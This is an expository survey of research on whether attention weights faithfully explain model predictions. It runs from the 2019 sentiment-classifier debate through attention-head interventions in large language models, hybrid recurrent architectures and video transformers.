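*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a negative film review that concludes "what a waste of time". The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlighted *waste*. Jain and Wallace then searched for different weights and found a set that emphasised *was* instead, but the prediction was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that *waste* and *was* cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a map that highlights either one is misleading.

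They first tested whether attention weights agree with two saliency methods, gradients and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 179 words, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leave-one-out. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), whose sentences average 19 words, it was about 0.39 and 0.34. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on roughly 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

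This measure counts every pair of words equally, although readers of a heatmap care about the few darkest words. In a review of 179 words, about 89% of the pairs include no word from the top ten. Two methods could agree on the most important words and still get a low score because they order the unimportant ones differently.

The correlation also depended on how much the network mixed the words together. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, τ for gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.69 on SST. They thought insights into such simple models were of little use, but they also reported that these models classified texts about as well as the LSTM, so a more readable model may lose very little accuracy on sentiment analysis.

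Jain and Wallace's experiments that changed the weights drew most of the later criticism. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

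The equations show how this can happen. The final layer multiplies the average vector by $\theta$, so the total is also a weighted average of the scores $\theta\cdot h_t$ that each position would get alone. Suppose the LSTM has carried the negative signal from *waste* to its neighbours, so that three positions have scores of −4, −4.5 and −5. Any set of attention weights then gives a total between −5 and −4, which is a probability between 0.007 and 0.018. The prediction hardly depends on the weights because the vector at every position already encodes the negative sentiment.

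Measuring the change in probability also hides some real effects. If a review's score moves from −5 to −10, the prediction is far more negative, but the predicted probability that the review is positive falls by less than 0.01, which is within the permitted change. Clear-cut reviews are therefore the easiest to find alternative weights for.

Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights did change the prediction when a classifier had decided from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicated the disease. They cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth. They did not test translation.

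### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, however the words were processed before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

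They used reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, sorted into five or ten ratings, and questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted by topic. Some of their networks applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In these networks, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a random sentence changed it in about 2% to 5%. So the weights contained some information about importance, but in most texts the decision stayed the same without the top-ranked sentence.

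A single removal may have little effect because the text repeats itself. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flipped. A good ranking should reach that point after few removals. They compared four:

| Ranking | How it orders the items |
|---|---|
| Random | By chance |
| Attention | By the size of the weight |
| Gradient | By how fast the decision's score changes with the weight |
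| Product | By weight times gradient |

Attention usually did better than the random order but often much worse than the two rankings that used gradients. In every network with an encoder to mix in context, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner than attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did sooner than the gradient ranking. This comparison favors gradients because, unlike attention weights, they are specific to the decision being overturned.

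Another problem was the number of words that had to be removed. When a network applied attention directly to all the words, after a recurrent encoder had read the whole text, its decision often didn't change until a very large share of them had been removed. Even a perfect ranking would then be a poor explanation, since no reader can take in hundreds of words as the reason for one rating.

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder was spreading the evidence across the text, so they built two other kinds of network. One used an encoder that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and its decisions flipped after far fewer removals. The other had no encoder and needed the fewest removals. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better, but the networks were less accurate. On IMDB's ten ratings, the version that applied attention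 to all the words scored 45.4% without an encoder and 49.1% with the recurrent one.

This fits Jain and Wallace's result with their simplest encoder. In both cases, the attention map was more informative when the vector at each position still mostly represented the word there.

### Retraining the model with other weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates poorly with saliency methods, but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second set of weights does not make the first explanation false. A binary classifier reduces some 179 weights to a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights could produce that number.

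They also objected that nobody had shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights in a trained network separately for each review. A fair comparison would require a complete network, trained in the usual way, that attends to different words on every review and still predicts the same labels.

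Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran baselines, first testing whether the tasks need attention at all. They trained networks whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for all words. On IMDB, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive reviews found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. On SST it fell from 0.831 to 0.822, and on two sets of news articles by less than 0.01. They dropped the news articles from their later tests, because testing a network that doesn't need attention gives no information about whether attention can explain predictions.

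As their next baseline, they measured how much the attention weights varied by chance when they trained the same network from eight random seeds. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis they changed a great deal, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less remarkable.

Then they tested whether the learned weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and gave it fixed weights from various sources. If the LSTM's weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do better with them. The table gives F1 scores, with the diabetes task for comparison.

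| Network and weights | SST | IMDB | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.775 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.706 |
| Simpler network, equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Simpler network, its own learned weights | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Simpler network, LSTM's weights | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Simpler network, adversary's weights | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.503 |

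On IMDB, the simpler network with borrowed weights did as well as the full LSTM. The weights were therefore far from arbitrary.

The adversary in the last row is the complete rival network that Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for. They trained it to match the predictions of the original network while attending to different words, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

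Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ is the original model. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference in weights. On IMDB, the adversary's attention weights reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of about 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905. At a divergence of 0.691, the F1 score was still 0.888.

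The retraining supports Jain and Wallace by showing that such a rival exists. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that alternative weights can be found for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking for one true account of a model. They add that searching separately for each review makes these weights seem much easier to find than they are. For a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary spread it over several.

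They also note that the adversary's weights were a poor guide for the simpler network, which scored 0.700 on IMDB with those weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They conclude that ordinary training teaches attention something real about which words matter. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The adversary's LSTM may have moved information about *brilliant* to the position of *by*, in which case a large weight on *by* correctly shows where that network got its evidence. The simpler network can't use such a weight because it sees only the word *by* at that position. Weights that fall on informative words therefore score well on this test, whether or not the original network relied on those words.

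### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues suspected that both sides had generalized from an unusual task. They compared classifying a single text with tasks in which attention links two texts, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the attention weights with equal ones, either from the start of training or only when testing a finished network, and separately tried shuffling the learned weights.

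| Dataset | Original score | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights only in testing | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (ratings) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

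The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where they measure overlap with a human translation.

To explain the contrast, Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention over a single text is only a gate, a component that turns the signal from each word up or down. They write a gate as

$$h(X)=f(X)\odot\sigma\big(g(X)\big)$$

This becomes the attention layer of the sentiment classifier if $f$ leaves the word vectors unchanged, $g$ is the scoring function $c\cdot\tanh(Wh_t+b)$ and softmax replaces $\sigma$. Each word's score then depends only on that word's own vector. In translation, the score also depends on what the decoder is about to produce, so the same source word can get a large weight at one step and almost none at the next. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that weights learned on single texts do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

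The algebra supports comparing attention to a gate, except that softmax weights must add up to a fixed total, so giving one word more weight leaves less for the others. An ordinary gate can open or close for every word at once. But the conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow, because if a gate nearly shuts out one word and lets another through, that is part of how the network reached its answer, and a map of the gate would show it.

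The experiments also fit the claim less well than their summary suggests. Vashishth and colleagues describe the losses on single texts as slight, but changing the weights of a finished network lowered performance on IMDB and Yelp by 5 to 11 percentage points across the two designs they tested. When the network had equal weights from the start of training, the losses were mostly around one point or less. So a sentiment classifier that has learned to use attention depends on it, even though a classifier can learn to manage without it. An explanation of a finished model concerns what that model depends on, so the larger losses are the relevant ones.

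With equal weights, accuracy on the sentence pairs in SNLI fell to about 34%, which is chance for three possible answers. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the network, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors. The second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights, so fixing them removes its influence completely. The drop shows that attention was essential, but it would have been just as essential if the words with the largest weights had been poor guides to the reasons for the answer.

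The type of task only partly explains how much changing the attention weights affects performance. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the self-attention weights in BERT, performance fell substantially on single texts as well. They explain that each self-attention weight depends on two positions, so self-attention is not comparable to a gate. The small effects in the earlier sentiment experiments therefore came largely from the design of the classifiers, and are weak evidence of how changing the weights would affect a modern transformer on the same review.

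### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were still defending attention as a way to explain predictions. Participants in the dispute mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to answer that question. They usually trace the computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point along the way, where each word's representation may already include information from other words.

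Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient takes one line of code and, for many methods, one backward pass through the network. They are replying to the usual practical arguments for attention, that it takes little compute and is easy to extract. Both also find it odd that researchers validated attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly. They cite work in which saliency methods gave better word alignments than attention even in translation, the task for which researchers first drew attention maps.

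They don't claim saliency solves the problem. Removing words creates unnatural inputs, and some saliency methods have given unreliable results. A single score per word also cannot show how words combine, as in *not good*. They accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do. Their argument is strong for the narrow purpose they define, if a developer can tell which saliency method to trust.

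Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) showed how hard that can be in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They repeated the comparison of rankings on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using newer saliency methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME hides random groups of words and fits a simple model to the effects. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those it has for a blank input. For DistilBERT, which has many heads and layers, they used attention rollout. The table shows the average Kendall's τ.

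| Methods compared | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

On DistilBERT, the saliency methods agreed with one another about as poorly as with attention. Neely and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should stop using agreement as a test of attention. They add that several rankings may be equally valid, since people would struggle to order the less important words in a review. Low agreement scores can also understate how similar the explanations are. In one SST example, nearly all the heatmaps highlighted *technically* and looked much alike, but the average τ was 0.01.

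Their objection is convincing for transformers but weaker for the LSTMs that Jain and Wallace studied. On those LSTMs, LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well even though they work in quite different ways, while attention agreed with neither. The two methods could share an error, but more likely attention missed something that both detected.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match human intuition. That would select for plausible maps, which may not be faithful. For future work, they also suggest building artificial data with a single correct ranking, so that each method's output could be checked against it.

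### Why the weights mislead, and attempts to repair them

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute. It found that the papers often did not cite one another and tested different tasks and models, which made their results hard to compare. It also collects several explanations of why attention weights mislead.

One explanation is that a meaningless token can acquire a meaningful vector. If someone adds random letters to every review, the network may learn a vector for one of them that resembles the vector for *good*, and attention will then select it. Another explanation distinguishes the attention a word gets from its polarity, meaning how strongly it counts towards "positive" or "negative". When the two match only loosely, the prediction can stay stable under different weights. A third explanation is that the LSTM produces vectors so similar that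 it makes little difference which of them gets the weight, much as in the example with scores between −5 and −4.

This last diagnosis suggests a repair. Bibal and colleagues describe training methods that push the vectors apart or tie each one more closely to its own word, and report that the resulting maps were more faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), multiply each attention weight by a second learned score that belongs to the word itself:

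$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_i$$

A word such as *waste* can then have a high score $s_i$ in every review, while $\alpha_i$ depends on the context. Another possible repair is to force the weights to concentrate on fewer words, but according to the survey this may make them less faithful. All these methods change how the model is trained, so they cannot explain a model that is already in use. Training can also produce a model whose attention maps mislead people about the words it relies on.

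### BERT and large language models

More recent work on sentiment mostly treats plain attention as a baseline to improve on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists attention rollout and relevance propagation as the two methods that have since become standard for transformers.

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compared their method with eleven others, including raw attention and rollout, on a BERT model that classified reviews from Amazon, Yelp, SST and IMDB. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens in the order each method ranked them. Contrast-CAT came first on every dataset, followed by two other methods based on the network's internal vectors. On average, removing its top-ranked tokens reduced the model's confidence 1.3 times as much as removing those chosen by the second-best method.

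Contrast-CAT still uses attention, but multiplies a token's average attention weight by the gradient and by the difference between the token's vector and a vector from a text of another class. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two classes have in common. For the review "It is very slow", it gave the highest score to *slow*, which an earlier gradient-based method had missed. Its lead over other methods in deletion tests comes partly from how it selects its maps. It computes many candidate maps for each review, runs a deletion test on them and discards the ones that do badly. It is then compared, in another deletion test, with methods that had no such selection.

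Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, traced another difficulty in evaluating these methods on large language models to the average size of the importance scores. Instead of deleting a fixed set of words, some newer tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, and measure how well the model's output is preserved. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps 60% of the text, while one with an average of 0.1 keeps only 10%, so the first may do better simply because it leaves the model more to read. Raw attention weights would do especially badly because they sum to 1, so they would keep an average of one token from a 100-token review.

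Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. They also run each test twice, once letting the model recompute its attention after some words are removed and once holding the attention weights at their original values. With the weights held fixed, the output changes mainly because content is missing, not because attention has shifted to other words. The first version shows which words could be useful to the model, while the second comes closer to showing how the model used them in the original text.

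They applied these tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classification and open-ended writing, with last-layer attention as one baseline. Their method, which combines attention scores with gradients, did well when the highly ranked words were removed, but no method was consistently best when only those words were kept. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Older results that put attention below other methods may partly reflect differences in scale.

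Attention weights' lack of a sign remains a problem at any scale. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared maps for an IMDB review in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that raw attention shows how tokens mix but not, by itself, the positive or negative meaning that drives the prediction.

Still, a large model's attention weights contain more information than the usual map shows. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) is about tracing a language model's output to its sources, not about sentiment. Its method learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict what would happen if part of the source text were missing. The combined scores were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. But the method has to learn which heads to count by actually removing text, a step that a plain average over heads skips.

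## Large language models: testing what single attention heads do

Averaging attention over a large model's heads hides most of what they do, so researchers usually study one head at a time. They look at its attention pattern on many texts, form a hypothesis about what it contributes, and predict how the model's output should change if they switch the head off or block some of its connections. Then they make the change and check the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, links this approach to the sentiment experiments of 2019, which showed that an attention pattern alone is weak evidence of what causes a model's output.

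### Induction heads

The best-known case is the induction head, which helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described it in very small models. Suppose each word is one token, and a story mentions *Mrs Dursley* and later reaches *Mrs* again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of *Dursley* contains a record that *Mrs* came just before. At the second *Mrs*, the induction head's query matches this record, so the head puts its attention weight on *Dursley* and makes *Dursley* more likely as the next word.

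The match depends on the token before *Dursley* and hardly at all on *Dursley* itself, although on an attention map it looks like an association between *Mrs* and *Dursley*.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and its output must make that following token more likely. An attention map can show where the head attends, but not whether its output makes that token more likely.

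The hypothesis says that induction needs two heads in successive layers, so a one-layer model should not be capable of it. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models formed no induction heads and that their predictions improved little as a text went on. When they changed the design so that each key also contained part of the previous token's key, the predictions of one-layer models improved over the text too. Induction should also cause particular mistakes. During the short stretch of training in which the heads formed, models got better at completing *The Dursleys* but worse at predicting the first *Mrs Potter*, because they now gave *Dursley* a higher probability after *Mrs*.

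Olsson and colleagues then switched heads off to test their effect on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all of this improvement came from induction heads. They suggested that the same might hold for large models, but they had not switched off heads in their largest models and described the evidence from those models as correlational.

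Later work confirmed the narrower claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The two smaller models then predicted no better than chance, and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

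The broader claim has held up less well. In-context learning often means picking up a task from a few examples, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt*. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, in 12 models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it far more. Induction heads still had the larger effect on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, except in the smallest models, so part of the disagreement came from using "in-context learning" in two senses.

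Yin and Steinhardt identified the function-vector heads by their effect on the model's answers, not by their attention patterns. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer. Someone who looked only for striking attention maps could have missed the heads that mattered most for these tasks.

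Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead changed how a model was trained. They gave a billion-parameter model no reward for predicting tokens that induction could predict. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. They also tested both models on 34 tasks that required a new answer. When the examples in the prompt did not contain the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. When the examples could contain it, the scores were 19.5% and 20.6%. Strong induction heads are therefore not necessary for learning this kind of task from examples in the prompt.

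### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy a fact from a long text into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in an unrelated document and asked the model about it. They scored each head by how often its largest attention weight fell on the token in the hidden sentence that the model was then producing. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token answer scored 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

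This score measures how well a head's pattern matches the output, so it cannot show that the head caused the output. Wu and colleagues tested for causation by switching heads off. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some of its retrieval heads off, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, the model made up a different, equally fluent recommendation. Removing 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50, while removing random heads had a much smaller effect. Retrieval heads mattered little for questions that the model could answer directly from what it had learned in training.

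The maps also helped diagnose errors in models with all their heads intact. When a model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were attending to that passage, whereas they attended mostly to the first token, a common attention sink, when the model made something up.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the set of retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B is not fixed but changes considerably from one token to the next. On average, about 13 of the model's 1,024 heads met the criterion at each step, but 238 met it at some point. Removing the heads that were active at each step hurt performance more than removing about as many from a fixed list of the strongest heads. Removing random heads hurt it least.

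Some of that difference comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the active heads: they let the model produce the token first, then picked the heads that had attended to it. Still, a map from one well-known retrieval head may show nothing relevant at a step where other heads do the copying. *DySCO* (2026) instead selects heads by how much attention weight goes from the question to the context in realistic tasks, without requiring a literal copy.

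### Blocking chosen connections

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, a more selective test than switching off whole heads. The method sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero and divides the attention among the other positions.

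Their prompts were unfinished facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with *Apple*. They stopped the last position, where the model makes its prediction, from attending to the name *Beats Music*. They did this in every head across several neighbouring layers, because information blocked in one layer could still move in the next. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to collect the relation (*is owned by*) first and then information about the company.

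A small effect in such a test would be harder to interpret, because context mixing may already have carried information about the company to other positions. A large effect could come from disturbing those layers in general, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control.

Other parts of the model can also make up for a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, though the compensation was incomplete. Removing a head can therefore leave an answer almost unchanged even when the head contributed a great deal to it.

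### What a head fetches and why

Even when a test confirms that a connection matters, the map does not show what passed along it. Geva and colleagues translated GPT-2's vector at the last token of *Iron Man* into the words it most strongly suggested, which included *Marvel*, *Avenger*, *armor* and *Stark*. An attention map would show a weight on *Man* regardless of which of these a head extracted. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), heads that attend to the subject of a sentence can also extract facts that were not requested in the prompt.

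Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out why a head attends where it does, which the map does not show either. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They first break down the vector at each position into features, directions that tend to be active for a recognisable idea, such as "yellow". If the query position contains features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the key position contains features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the head's score before the softmax is approximately

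$$s\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{T}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Bias terms and whatever the features fail to capture make up the rest. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that raised the score and those that lowered it.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when *red* replaced *yellow*. They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attended from the colour to *banana* when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second,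 while "red" had the opposite effect. A map could therefore show a strong link between the colour and *banana* in either case, and whether that link meant a match or a clash would depend on which heads the map came from.

To test this account, they weakened a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries on the *yellow* prompt and added a "red" one. The first group then attended less to *banana*, the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

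This is much better evidence than an attention map, but it covers only a few worked examples. The method also explains the score of one pair of positions at a time, whereas a softmax weight depends on the scores for all the other positions too. On another prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change its answer. They suspect that other heads were compensating, because altering fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

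Similar tools now exist outside Anthropic. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into parts people can interpret. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a method from Fudan University for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

A description of what a head does in one task may not hold for its other tasks. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the same Claude model, one that earlier research had linked to measuring line width. The head also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so the obvious rule, that it responds to years from 1000 to 1999, is too broad.

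In another case, a head put a weight of 0.87 on the word *a* when the model read *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast*. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the position of *a*. When Luger and colleagues replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the weight fell to 0.08. The head seems to respond to places that do not belong together, but a reader who sees only the words on the map cannot tell this, and the weight on *a* looks like noise.

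### Models with few attention maps

Many current models are hybrids with no softmax weights in most of their layers. Those layers are recurrent (also called linear attention) and compress the text so far into a fixed-size state, which they update with each token. Qwen3.5-9B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 with softmax attention. The flagship Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, has roughly the same ratio, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that designers keep some softmax layers because their share mainly affects how well a model recalls earlier text.

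In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) examined how the recurrent and softmax attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B work together. They gave the model a dictionary of eight pairs, such as *mango=wood*, and asked for one of the values. One softmax layer put 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. They then took the output of the three recurrent layers just before it from a prompt that asked about a different word, and inserted it at the last position of the original prompt. In 99% of cases, the model gave the answer for that other word, and the softmax layer's attention moved to the other entry. The layer's attention map correctly showed which entry the model used, but the recurrent layers had determined which word to look up.

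When Zeng and colleagues removed those three layers' contribution, attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but every answer was still correct because later softmax layers recovered it. A removal test that measured only accuracy would have suggested that the recurrent layers did not matter.

Some of what shapes an answer may barely show up on an attention map. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) told hybrid models to answer only in French, then greeted them in English. When they kept the stored keys and values but reset the recurrent state, the model could still name French as the required language, but it replied in English. When they kept only the recurrent state, it replied in French but could no longer look up facts from the earlier text.

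Resetting half of a model's memory is unnatural, so they also combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text and was in the language requested in the second. The softmax maps of such a model might show where it found a fact, but they would be a poor guide to why it answered in a particular language.

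### Patterns as a source of hypotheses

Attention patterns are still a good place to start when choosing which heads to test. A model with a thousand heads has too many combinations of heads to test by removing each one, and both induction and retrieval heads have patterns distinctive enough for a program to find.

Attention patterns can help predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules: a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only if the brackets are also properly nested. A string such as ")(" satisfies only the first rule, and the models saw none like it in training. In some models, certain heads distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed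 than opened. Models that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

The researchers then removed the heads. Some types turned out to work against the nesting rule, even though their presence was a sign that the model followed it. Their attention patterns helped predict what the model would do, but strengthening those heads to make a model follow the rule more reliably could have had the opposite effect.

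## Video: checking whether attention follows the content over time

The content of a video changes while the grid of frames and patches stays the same, so it is simple to check whether an attention map follows the content. If a ball rolls across a table, attention to the ball should move with it. A map that stays on the same frame or corner whatever the video contains reflects position instead.

### Why video is harder than a still image

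Even a short clip has many positions. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a transformer that classifies actions. By default it takes 8 frames and cuts each into 14 by 14 patches, for a total of 1,568. With a classification token added, a head in which every position attends to all positions has 1,569 × 1,569 weights, or about 2.5 million.

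Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, which can make both attention maps and deletion tests misleading. Suppose a cup is visible in all eight frames of a clip and gets 0.48 of the attention, or 0.06 per frame, while a hand visible in only one frame gets 0.10. The hand looks brighter on the map, although the cup has almost five times as much weight in total. In a deletion test, removing one frame may not change the model's output if the next frame contains the same information.

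Motion is visible only across multiple frames. Opening a drawer and closing it can produce the same frames in opposite orders, and an attention map that highlights the drawer throughout would look equally sensible for both actions.

Attention across time matters more on some datasets than others. Bertasius and colleagues tested a version of TimeSformer whose patches could attend only to their own frame. On Kinetics-400, which contains clips of 400 kinds of human action, its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best version that also used attention across time. On Something-Something V2, where the classes depend on how someone handles an object, the figures were 36.6% and 59.5%. Objects and scenery are enough to recognise many Kinetics actions, so a plausible map from a Kinetics model is weak evidence that its attention follows movement.

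A video attention map also takes time to read. For eight frames it is a row of eight pictures, but for a one-minute video it is another one-minute video, which the viewer has to compare with the original.

### Joint and divided attention

In joint space-time attention, each patch attends to every patch in every frame, so one row of weights covers the whole clip. This takes 1,569 comparisons per patch in the example above, and the total computation rises steeply for longer videos.

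In divided space-time attention, each patch first attends to the patches at the same place in the other frames, and then to the patches in its own frame. With the classification token included in both steps, each patch makes 9 + 197 = 206 comparisons. *VidTr* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design, which needed 3.3 times less memory than joint attention without losing accuracy.

The saving makes the maps harder to read, because neither step has a weight for two patches that differ in both place and time. To find how much patch $p$ in frame $t$ draws on patch $p'$ in frame $t'$, we have to multiply a weight from each step:

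$$w=\alpha^{\text{space}}_{(p,t)\to(p',t)}\times\alpha^{\text{time}}_{(p',t)\to(p',t')}$$

This leaves out residual connections.

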